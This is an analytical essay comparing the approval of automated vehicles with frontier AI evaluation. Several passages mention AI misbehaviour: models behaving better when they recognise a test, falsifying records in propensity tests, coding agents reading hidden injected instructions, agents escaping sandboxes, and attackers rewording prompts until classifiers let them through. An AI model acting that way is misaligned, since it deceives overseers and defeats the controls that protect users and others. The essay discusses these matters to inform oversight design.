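# What the approval of automated vehicles can teach the evaluation of general-purpose AI

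## How automated vehicles are approved and how general-purpose AI models are tested

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while the system is active, with no human supervising. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The most capable are called frontier models. Both kinds of system learn much of their behaviour from data and meet situations that did not come up in training or testing. Someone has to decide, from a limited number of tests, whether each is safe enough to release.

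Governments have spent about ten years agreeing how to approve automated vehicles, whereas in most countries the developer of an AI model alone decides whether to release it. Some parts of vehicle approval may work for any complex system that learns from data, including general-purpose AI models, but others may work only because driving is a single, familiar task done in places that an engineer can describe.

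### Type approval and the levels of automation

Type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle type meets a regulation. It is required before sale and covers the design rather than each car. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, sets out the usual procedure. The manufacturer applies, provides documents explaining the system's basic design and its links to the rest of the vehicle, and submits a representative vehicle to a technical service, the organisation that runs the approval tests. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval. It then gives the type a number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation, as it must also do when it refuses or withdraws an approval. Every vehicle of the type carries a mark with the letter E and the approving country's number.

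A 1958 treaty makes that mark valid in the other countries that are party to it. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the treaty had 62 parties in June 2026, and a vehicle produced under it in one of them can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China are not parties. In the United States no agency approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with federal standards, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Anyone who proposes "vehicle approval" as a model for AI therefore means the European and UN system, which the United States, where most of the leading AI developers work, does not use for cars.

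The industry uses the SAE J3016 standard, which sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At level 2 it does both, but the human watches the road and remains the driver. The UN regulation on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, puts these systems at level 2 because they can do only parts of the driving task. From level 3 up, the system does the whole task. A level 3 system may ask a human to take over, and the human must be ready to do so. A level 4 system needs no such help within its limits, and a level 5 system has no limits of place or weather. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to a regulator, because the human stops supervising and the safety argument has to rest on the system's own competence.

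The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, traffic) in which an automated driving system (ADS) is designed to work.

### From lane keeping to the whole driving task

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first international regulation for an ADS in traffic. Governments adopted it in June 2020 at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva that negotiates vehicle rules. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The original text also capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited the system's use to motorway queues. The amended version, in force since 4 January 2023, allows speeds up to 130 km/h and includes rules for lane changes.

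While active, the system has to handle every situation, including its own failures. When it nears a limit, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take back control. The limit may be known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route, or unexpected, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. When the demand is issued, any on-board display the driver was using for something else has to switch off. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can bring the car to a standstill. The driver can override the system at any time. For approval, the manufacturer has to satisfy the technical service in an inspection of its safety approach, in track tests and in tests on public roads.

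The regulation requires that the system cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Drivers differ in which collisions they could prevent, so testers need a benchmark to apply this standard. Another requirement refers to what a "competent and careful human driver" would notice. Based on this idea, testers use a model of such a driver, called the reference driver, to decide which crashes a system should have avoided.

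Automated vehicles are much easier to test on roads with no crossing or oncoming traffic, because fairly few things can go wrong there and testers can write them down as scenarios. A scenario is a described sequence of events in which the system is tested, such as another car cutting in from the next lane. Once every parameter has a value (for example, the other car is 20 km/h slower and moves in 15 metres ahead), it is a concrete scenario, which testers can reproduce on a test track. Coverage is how fully a set of scenarios represents the situations that the system will meet. Exposure is how often a situation occurs in real use, which helps testers tell common dangers from rare ones.

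City streets lack these advantages, but by the mid-2020s they were where the industry did its business. AFP, citing the International Energy Agency, reported that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. Manufacturers feared that a vehicle developed for one market would not be admitted to another. The World Forum responded with two texts that have the same content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which apply to an ADS on any kind of road. Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from passenger cars and buses to heavy lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. The new rules begin at level 3, according to All About Industries, *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, so they do not cover driver assistance.

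A wider field of application required a different kind of test. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the new texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail marks, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a site that collects the papers of the UN vehicle bodies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In-service monitoring requires the manufacturer to watch the system after release and report safety-relevant events to the authority.

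The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the ADS. It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. Its description of the ODD must cover geographic limits, road types and their speed limits, weather, light, and the other road users the system will meet. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data in a form that investigators can read.

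Sidley's lawyers point out that the GTR contains requirements on driving behaviour, such as "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical threshold for any of them. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) describes the overall standard as performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. *Competent and careful driver*, a draft passage for the official guidance summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply that comparison, and does not rank any method above the others. This weakens the usual contrast between the two fields, because vehicle regulators have agreed on a criterion in words but are still working out what would count as meeting it.

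### The legal position at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum's members voted twice. More than half of the parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and unanimously backed the new UN Regulation. In the second vote, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules as a GTR to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The secretariat's summary, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (available from GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), also lists 92 amendments that adapt existing vehicle regulations to automated driving, including some for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

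In December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet law anywhere, although press coverage made its adoption sound more final than it was. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force in roughly a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated the estimate in July. The treaty procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent the parties to the 1958 agreement what it still called a draft regulation, with the number 185 in brackets. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice, and if adopted it enters into force on the same day. The six months run out at the end of January 2027, which fits the forecast of "January 2027" that François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party responsible, gave to AFP. If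 there are still 62 parties, thirteen objections would stop the regulation, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote.

Adopting the regulation would not bind every party. A party that objects stays outside it, and one that agrees may still decline to apply it from the first day. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) stresses that the regulation grants no automatic approval and only provides a common framework within which states can issue approvals.

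The vote established the GTR, but the GTR has no direct effect on any party's law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety agency, each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and a party that finds it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the text into federal regulation. NHTSA has instead begun to revise its voluntary guidance, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

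Other large markets have their own rules. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out a type-approval procedure for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

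Experts are already fixing problems in the text. The guidance on how manufacturers and authorities should interpret it was still a draft when it went to the working party in September, according to the GlobalAutoRegs entry for the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The working party's new workshop on implementation first met in October, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper of 30 September that found some requirements with no matching assessment and some assessments with no matching requirement.

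### How developers and governments test AI models

There is no international treaty or approval mark for frontier model testing. It relies on methods that developers and a few government institutes have built up, mostly since 2023, and on some recent legislation.

The most common method is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do at its best. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, usually with tools and several attempts at each, and counts the successes. The tasks are often dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or solving problems that arise in laboratory work with a pathogen. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability. A tester who writes poor instructions, or withholds a tool that a real attacker would have, gets a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model is weak. This problem hardly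 arises with an ADS, because its makers want to show how well it can drive. Developers of general-purpose models, however, benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Tests on the model alone leave out the person who uses it. Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how they do. These trials are slow and expensive, and developers run far fewer of them than automated tests.

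If a model fails at a dangerous task in a capability evaluation, even when experts push it, evaluators can argue that it is safe in that respect regardless of what its users intend or how it tends to behave. If the model succeeds, safety depends instead on safeguards, such as filters and restricted access, and on the model's own tendencies. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, the tester might simulate an office in which the model can reach its target only by falsifying a record, run the situation many times, and count how often the model falsifies it. The weakness of this method is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises that the office is simulated may behave better there than it would in a real one.

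Several developers have published frameworks that state what they will do with test results, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold may still go on sale with those safeguards in place. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results, and can rewrite the framework afterwards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework but lets them decide most of its content.

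Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release, under agreements with the developers. They can share their findings with the developer and sometimes publish them, but neither has the power to block a release.

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to vehicle regulation. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European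 Commission could enforce them. The Commission may demand information, evaluate a model itself, and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The Act does not require models to be approved before release.

The EU therefore requires an authority's approval before a driverless shuttle goes on sale, but not before a frontier model is released. One reason is that the AI Act requires assessment before sale for systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and a general-purpose model has no single use by which to class it. Even for high-risk systems, providers mostly carry out the assessment themselves. China goes further than the EU in one respect, generally requiring companies to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before they offer generative AI services to the public. That assessment deals largely with the content the service produces.

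### Who has compared the two fields, and why

The comparison appeals mostly to engineers who have worked on safety-critical machines and find AI testing less formal than the testing they are used to. Missy Cummings is the best-known example. She holds a doctorate in the design of joint human-automated systems, has worked on unmanned vehicles for twenty years, and joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021. Her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published soon after she left that post, draws five lessons for AI regulation.

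Her first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, and the error stays hidden until something triggers it. The second is that failures are hard to predict. Nobody had anticipated phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, yet by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Third, estimating probabilities is not the same as having judgement. In June 2022 a robotaxi from the company Cruise began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn too, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it. Fourth, models need maintenance because the world changes. In March 2023 another Cruise car drove into an articulated bus because it had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the correct laser measurements.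 Fifth, behaviour that is cautious in one car, such as stopping whenever the system is uncertain, can cause problems when many cars do it. If twenty cars lose their connection at once, they block a street.

Parts of Cummings's article are out of date. She argued that cars and language models work on the same principles, since both guess the next step from statistics, but that the stakes differ because a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you. Three years later, developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the difference in stakes no longer holds. Her claim that language models "simply cannot cope" with missing information reflects the systems of 2023. Her figure of at least 25 deaths combines self-driving cars with driver-assistance systems, which require a human to watch the road and which the new UN regulations do not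 cover.

The lessons depend less on the claim about shared principles than she suggests. Any system that learns from data and is used in an open world can have hidden faults, behave unexpectedly and go out of date, whatever its internal workings. Vehicle regulators have since run into the same difficulty. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Its paper, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, raises concerns that people who evaluate language models would recognise: it is hard to see how the model reaches a decision, results are hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

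Cummings wanted agencies to set "reasonable operating boundaries" for systems that use AI and to issue permits on that basis, rather than ban or pause AI. She also wanted the agencies to have enough technical staff to argue with industry. In 2023 the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed a more technical version of the same idea, which was to apply the operational design domain (ODD) itself to AI. A manufacturer can state a car's boundaries as road types, speeds and weather, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent list for a model that answers whatever its users type.

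## Defining where a system may be used

Testers can check a claim that a system drives safely only if the claim specifies the conditions, such as motorways by day in dry weather or light rain. The operational design domain (ODD) sets out those conditions, and the rest of vehicle approval refers to it. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities judge a system's driving in the context of its ODD. A risk counts as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the same domain. The ODD also sets the conditions under which a driver may stop supervising, because the UN driver-assistance regulation defines an automated driving system as one that can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD.

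### What an ODD contains

An ODD lists attributes and the values the system accepts for each. For example, rain is an attribute and "none or light" is a value. The Commission's regulation leaves the values to the manufacturer but names attributes the system must be able to recognise: rain and snow, time of day, brightness, fog, road and lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. A draft from the European Commission (2021) also had an entry for the member states and specific areas in which the system had passed an assessment against local traffic rules.

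The limits on where a system may be used often depend on each other. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an operational design domain into a taxonomy of parameters and their ranges, and an ontology of how the parameters affect one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They write that some of the ranges are obvious, but the relations can be almost impossible to define beforehand, so the description often stays incomplete.

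The table below sets out an ODD for an imaginary car with a motorway lane-keeping system. The road type and the 130 km/h ceiling come from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers such systems. The other values are examples of what a cautious manufacturer might choose.

| Attribute | Stated limit | How the car detects it | What the car does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | No pedestrians or cyclists, barrier between directions | Map, satellite position, cameras | Hands over before the motorway ends |
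| Area | Germany and Austria | Satellite position | Hands over before the border |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Wheel sensors | Holds its speed down |
| Detection range | At least 50 m ahead | Continuous self-check of the sensors | Slows as the range shrinks, then hands over |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Cameras | Hands over |
| Rain and snow | Up to moderate rain, no snow | Rain sensor, thermometer, cameras | Slows, then hands over |
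| Light | Day, or night with headlights | Light sensor | Switches on the headlights |
| Roadworks | None | Map data, cameras reading signs | Hands over |

The speed and detection-range rows have to be read together, because the ODD includes a speed of 130 km/h and a detection range of 50 m, but not both at once. Regulation No. 157 distinguishes the top speed that the manufacturer declares for the best conditions from the maximum operational speed, which the system sets according to what its sensors can detect at the time. If a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² for a stationary obstacle, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or about 148 m at 130 km/h. The regulation treats the risk of a collision as imminent if avoiding it would take harder braking than that. If spray cuts the detection range to 80 m, the car can safely drive at up to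 about 93 km/h, and at 50 m it can drive at up to 72 km/h.

Each operational design domain (ODD) applies to one use of the car. The Commission's regulation defines an "ADS feature" as an application of the automated driving system's hardware and software designed for a specific use within an ODD. Draft UN guidance on operation outside the ODD, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, likewise replaces "The ADS" with "An ADS feature". The same sensors and software could drive on motorways under one ODD and park in a multi-storey car park under another.

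An ODD does not define how other traffic behaves, so two motorways can match on every row of the table even if drivers on one of them habitually tailgate. In April 2026, WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposed correcting a passage on safety cases in the UN guidance for this reason. Manufacturers also do not yet have a shared vocabulary for describing ODDs. A list on GlobalAutoRegs includes an "ODD description taxonomy" among the subjects that the original versions of the new UN rules do not address.

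The manufacturer sets the limits, so it can exclude difficult conditions instead of building a system that can handle them. This is legitimate, because a system that never drives in snow does not need to pass tests in snow. However, buyers will pay less for a car that drives itself on fewer days.

### How a vehicle leaves its ODD

Conditions change while the car is moving, so the system has to track whether it is still within its limits. The Commission's regulation requires it to determine whether the conditions for activation hold, detect when one of them no longer does, and anticipate exits from the operational design domain (ODD). A software monitor can do this by comparing sensor readings, map data and the time with the stated limits.

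Anticipation matters because handing control to the driver takes time, and sudden fog comes with much less warning than a mapped motorway exit. Regulation No. 157 also lists missing lane markings and approaching emergency vehicles among the unplanned events that require a handover. The transition demand must not endanger anyone, and the system has to control whatever the driver needs to resume driving, such as wipers, lights and the demister.

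An unanswered demand triggers a minimum risk manoeuvre, as does a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. The regulation's definitions allow for a lane change during the manoeuvre and list possible stopping areas, from an emergency lane or hard shoulder to the car's own lane. Stopping on a hard shoulder is clearly safer than stopping in a live lane, but there may not be one.

A fully automated vehicle may have no driver to hand over to. When it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain, the Commission's regulation requires it to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and to signal that it is doing so. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. At that rate, a lorry travelling at 80 km/h takes between five and six seconds and about 62 m to stop. The vehicle may move off again only after its self-checks or a human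 operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. A remote operator can confirm this or request a stop but may not drive the vehicle.

Regulators are still refining this part of the rules. The final text of UN Regulation No. 185, from June 2026, amended the fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). One table now refers to fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" instead of a "minimal risk manoeuvre" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The new term is a weaker claim about safety, since a stopped vehicle can still be a hazard. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the body that publishes the six levels of automation, points out a related gap in reporting. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach that condition when necessary, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define.

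### Khlaaf's ODD for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argued that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without first defining its conditions of use. A general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to work through all the risks. She proposed writing operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems and using them to search for hazards.

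She distinguishes system requirements, which describe what a system is for, from safety requirements, which concern the harm it may do. For a car, moving into the right lane for the next turn is a system requirement. A corresponding safety requirement might forbid the car to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². In her view, aligning a model with human values is a kind of system requirement. It cannot replace a safety assessment, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone.

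Her ODD has five categories:

- Application or domain, with 17 examples, such as human health, law, and security and defence.
- Users and agents, who include end users, people who label training data and people whose data the model learned from. She separates nine purposes that a "human in the loop" might serve, such as correcting the system, justifying its decisions or being accountable for them.
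- Vector, the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code, the user interface or the maintenance arrangements.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, race, disability and language.
- Assets, such as data, money, computing power and staff.

For a given application, the assessor goes through the categories, looks for hazards that arise where categories interact, and writes an entry for each hazard. One of Khlaaf's examples is an image classifier that looks for skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups, and the trigger is using the classifier on skin that is not white. The application is human health, the person concerned is the end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the asset is data. The potential effect is a missed cancer, or a cancer classified as benign.

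Each hazard then gets a risk index that combines its severity and likelihood. The skin-cancer entry has the index 2B because its severity is "critical", the second of four levels, and its likelihood is "probable", the second of five. The team chooses mitigations, works out the index again, and repeats until no undesirable risk remains.

Khlaaf uses aviation to explain why each use of a system needs its own assessment. Authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard assessment covers a "generic" vehicle across all domains. She concludes that it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. Even when two applications share a risk, its source and consequences may differ.

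Aviation suggests an intermediate step. American rules also let a manufacturer obtain a type certificate for an engine or a propeller on its own. The aircraft maker can rely on that certificate but must still show that the whole aircraft is safe. Similarly, a model developer could publish tested limits for a model, and each company that built a product on it could assess the product. However, an engine affects the aircraft in a few ways that engineers can measure, such as thrust, heat and vibration, while nobody can yet list the ways a model's behaviour may change in a new product.

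Khlaaf's categories also serve a different purpose from the rows of a vehicle's ODD. A sensor can detect rain or road type and a monitor can compare the reading with a limit, whereas vectors and assets help a person think of what could go wrong. Her framework is meant for risk assessment and includes neither a monitor nor a fallback. It is also laborious, because even for a single application, her lists give 16 roles, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, or 2,128 combinations before the assessor considers any vector, although many will be irrelevant.

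A manufacturer whose vehicle drives poorly in snow can exclude snow from its ODD. If the maker of a skin-cancer classifier excluded dark skin, however, the product's conditions of use would be discriminatory. Protected characteristics therefore belong in a list of the people for whom a system has to work, which vehicle ODDs do not usually contain.

### Who decides what a model is for

Khlaaf's three example entries each specify an application. That is easy for a car or a cancer classifier, because the manufacturer decides what the product is for and builds it accordingly. The Commission's 2022 regulation could cover only three uses: driving in a predefined area, driving on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

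With a general-purpose model, downstream developers and users make that choice. In the skin photograph example, a clinic might use a classifier made for the purpose. A start-up might build a mole-checking app on a general-purpose model, and the model's developer might never learn what the app does. A worried person might upload the picture to a chat assistant. A missed cancer is equally serious in all three cases, but with the chat assistant nobody has declared a medical use, so no assessment of that use exists. Even the start-up would struggle to complete Khlaaf's table, because the hazard lies in the training data, which the start-up probably cannot inspect.

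Misuse is a harder problem, because nobody who wants help with an attack will declare that as the intended use. Vehicle regulation deals with part of this without relying on the operational design domain (ODD) to stop attackers. The Commission's definition of operational safety includes hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse by occupants and other road users, and the rules leave unauthorised access to a separate UN regulation on cybersecurity.

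That division of labour does not carry over neatly to AI. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing a hostile environment from harming the system. A customer who pays for a model and asks it to write malware has hostile intent but has not broken into anything, and the harm falls on other people. Khlaaf allows a threat to be entered as a kind of hazard, so the table can at least include misuse. The likelihood of misuse is hard to estimate because it depends on how many times an attacker tries as well as on the model, and she leaves the estimation of likelihoods outside her paper. If a forbidden request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

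Another objection is that a model cannot reliably tell which domain it is in. Christensen and colleagues' method for building an ODD from recorded data shows what a monitor needs. They describe each set of operating conditions as a point x, a list of continuous numbers such as altitude and speed. Around every recorded point that lies inside the ODD they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine these functions:

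α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

New conditions count as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if their score, α(x), reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using held-out data, based on how often they will accept wrongly excluding conditions that belong inside. Any recorded point known to lie outside the ODD must score below a second, lower threshold. The team tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case.

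The method relies on meaningful coordinates. A model could convert a user's message into a list of numbers too, but closeness between two such lists would reflect similar wording and subject matter, and the same words can come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner. Users can also lie about the context. A company that builds on a model can state in its instructions that the model is being used in a dermatology clinic. This helps the model answer suitably, but the model has no independent sensor to check the claim, as a vehicle has for rain.

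### Limiting the product, its tools and its access

The most direct reply to these objections is to limit the product and leave the model general. UN drafters did something similar when they tied the ODD to a feature instead of the whole ADS. Suppose the start-up sells its mole checker only to clinics. The app accepts pictures from one type of camera, takes no free text and shows a doctor one of three results. The underlying model could still write poetry, but users couldn't ask for it through the app. The app's ODD could list the camera, the lighting, the distance from the skin and the age of the patient. Software can check most of these, and testers can vary them.

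This does not help with a product sold as able to do almost anything, such as a chat assistant or a model that developers reach through a programming interface. For these, the alternative to defining subjects is to limit the tools the model can use, what it may do with them, who may use the model and what it can access. An AI coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs to complete a programming task, is a good test case. The table below uses the same columns as the motorway ODD.

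| Attribute | Stated limit | What checks it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | One code repository, on a separate branch | Operating-system permissions | The write fails |
| Programs | Compiler, tests and formatter | A sandbox, meaning an environment closed off from the rest of the computer | The program does not start |
| Network | The company's own package server | Firewall | The connection fails |
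| Credentials | One key for this repository, none for live systems | The services that accept the key | The request fails |
| Users | Signed-in employees | Login system | No session starts |
| Time | Two hours | Scheduler | The session ends |
| Merging | Only after a developer approves | Repository settings | The change waits |
| Task | Bug fixes and tests | The model, perhaps a second model | The model may refuse |
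| Purpose | No code meant to harm others | The model, perhaps a second model, and the reviewer | The model may refuse |

Ordinary software can enforce the rows from files to merging, however the model interprets its instructions, but only imperfectly. The agent writes some of the tests it is allowed to run, so limiting which programs it can run does little unless the sandbox also restricts what those tests can do. Sandboxes have flaws, and some agents escaped theirs in 2026. The login system can identify the user without establishing what they want, and the repository can record a developer's approval of a change even if the developer never read it. Ordinary software cannot enforce the task and purpose rows, because checking them means interpreting a request, which again raises the problem of recognising the domain.

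A motorway ODD restricts the situations that the system will meet, which is why testers can list them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) also attaches a probability to each condition, so that test cases can match real use. The agent's permissions instead restrict the damage it can do. They do not make its situations any easier to list, because it may read any bug report or code comment, including one in which an outsider has hidden instructions for it. But the company can argue that the agent cannot delete customer records because it has no key to the database, and this argument does not require predicting the agent's behaviour. This kind of limit may be more useful for a safety case, although it gives no assurance that the agent does its job well.

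A system can still cause harm through the actions it is permitted to take. The agent might write code with a security flaw, and a tired reviewer might approve it, so that the flawed code runs on systems the agent could never reach itself. A chat assistant without tools is the extreme case, because it only produces text, which the user can act on anywhere. Removing permissions does not stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon. The model's developer can control who has access, for instance by checking customers before giving them the full model, or it can filter the model's answers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it loses these controls too, since whoever runs the model sets the permissions and can remove the filters.

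### Refusals and classifiers as a fallback

Developers rely on refusals and classifiers to enforce limits on subject matter. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the user's input, and sometimes the main model's output, and blocks what it classifies as forbidden. Both resemble a vehicle's fallback, since the system stops when, by its own assessment, it has reached a limit.

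A classifier is more like a vehicle's monitor than a refusal is, because it can keep working when the main model has been fooled. A refusal depends on the same model that carries out the task, so a prompt that misleads the model about the task may also mislead it about whether the task is allowed. Both work from text that the user wrote, though, so an attacker can adjust the text until it gets through.

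Refusals also differ from a vehicle's fallback in what happens next. A driverless vehicle that has stopped must not set off again until its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. After a refusal, a chat assistant is usually ready for the next message at once, and the cause, a user with a harmful aim, is still there. The equivalent rule would suspend the session or account until someone had reviewed it. Developers can do this, but doing so after every refusal would punish the many people who had asked something innocent. Unnecessary stops by a car also cause trouble, but a manufacturer can reduce them with better sensors. Better classifiers would reduce unnecessary refusals too, but when a nurse and a poisoner type the same question, a classifier can't tell them apart from the text.

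Just as an automated car hands over to its driver, a coding agent asks a developer to decide when it reaches a step it may not take alone. A level 3 car switches off the driver's other displays when it tells the driver to take over, but a developer may receive dozens of approval requests in a day and get into the habit of accepting them. Khlaaf's list of the purposes a human in the loop can serve is useful here, because a designer who uses it has to state whether the developer is there to catch errors or only to bear responsibility.

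A refusal can itself do harm, such as when someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack and the model declines to discuss medical matters. A better fallback would be to tell the person to call an ambulance. When an agent stops partway through a task, the harm depends on the state it leaves behind. If a coding agent stops halfway through a change, the developer can discard its branch without affecting anything else. If an agent stops halfway through moving records between two databases, both may be unusable. The designer has to plan how to recover, such as with a backup or a procedure that reverses the completed steps, just as a vehicle manufacturer has to plan how the car will stop. Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a software package, cannot be undone once other people have received the result, so the designer has to require approval before the agent takes them.

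## Choosing scenarios and measuring how much they cover

Even a narrow operational design domain (ODD), such as motorways in dry weather, contains more situations than anyone could test. Vehicle testers therefore describe a type of event, set ranges for the details that can vary, and choose tests from within those ranges. Testers of AI models also describe events and run individual tests, but they rarely set the ranges, so they have little basis for judging how much their tests leave out.

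### From a description to a single test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words or a sketch. A logical scenario lists the parameters that can vary and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. Because distances and speeds vary continuously, one logical scenario can produce an infinite number of concrete ones (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021, *The ConScenD Dataset*).

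UN Regulation No. 157 includes guidance on three critical scenarios, in which the automated car may be unable to avoid a collision. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the car. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which is dangerous if it was hiding a stationary vehicle. In the third, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The table below shows how the description of each scenario can be turned into a single test. The parameters come from the UN text, while the ranges and values are examples.

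| Level | Cut-in | Cut-out | Braking lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car in the next lane merges in front of the automated car | The car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary car | The car ahead brakes hard |
| Logical | Own speed 20–60 km/h; other car's speed 10–50 km/h; gap 5–50 m; sideways speed 0.5–1.5 m/s | Own speed 20–60 km/h; time gap 1–3 s; stationary car 20–100 m beyond the car ahead; sideways speed 0.5–1.5 m/s | Both cars at 20–60 km/h; time gap 1–3 s; braking at 2–10 m/s² |
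| Concrete | 60 km/h; 40 km/h; 15 m; 1 m/s | 60 km/h; 2 s; 40 m; 1 m/s | 60 km/h; 2 s (33 m); 6 m/s² |

In the concrete cut-in, the automated car is closing the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, so the cars would touch after 2.7 seconds if neither changed speed. If the gap were 10 metres, they would touch after 1.8 seconds. A small change in one value can turn an easy test into a hard one. The regulation uses the reference driver to decide which tests the car has to pass without a collision.

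The number of tests grows quickly as engineers add parameters. Trying ten values for each of the four parameters in the cut-in gives 10,000 concrete scenarios. The guidance also allows parameters such as road friction, curvature and lighting. Ten values for each of those three would bring the total to 10 million, which would take 19 years to run at one a minute. Testers therefore run most scenarios in simulation and only a small selection on a track.

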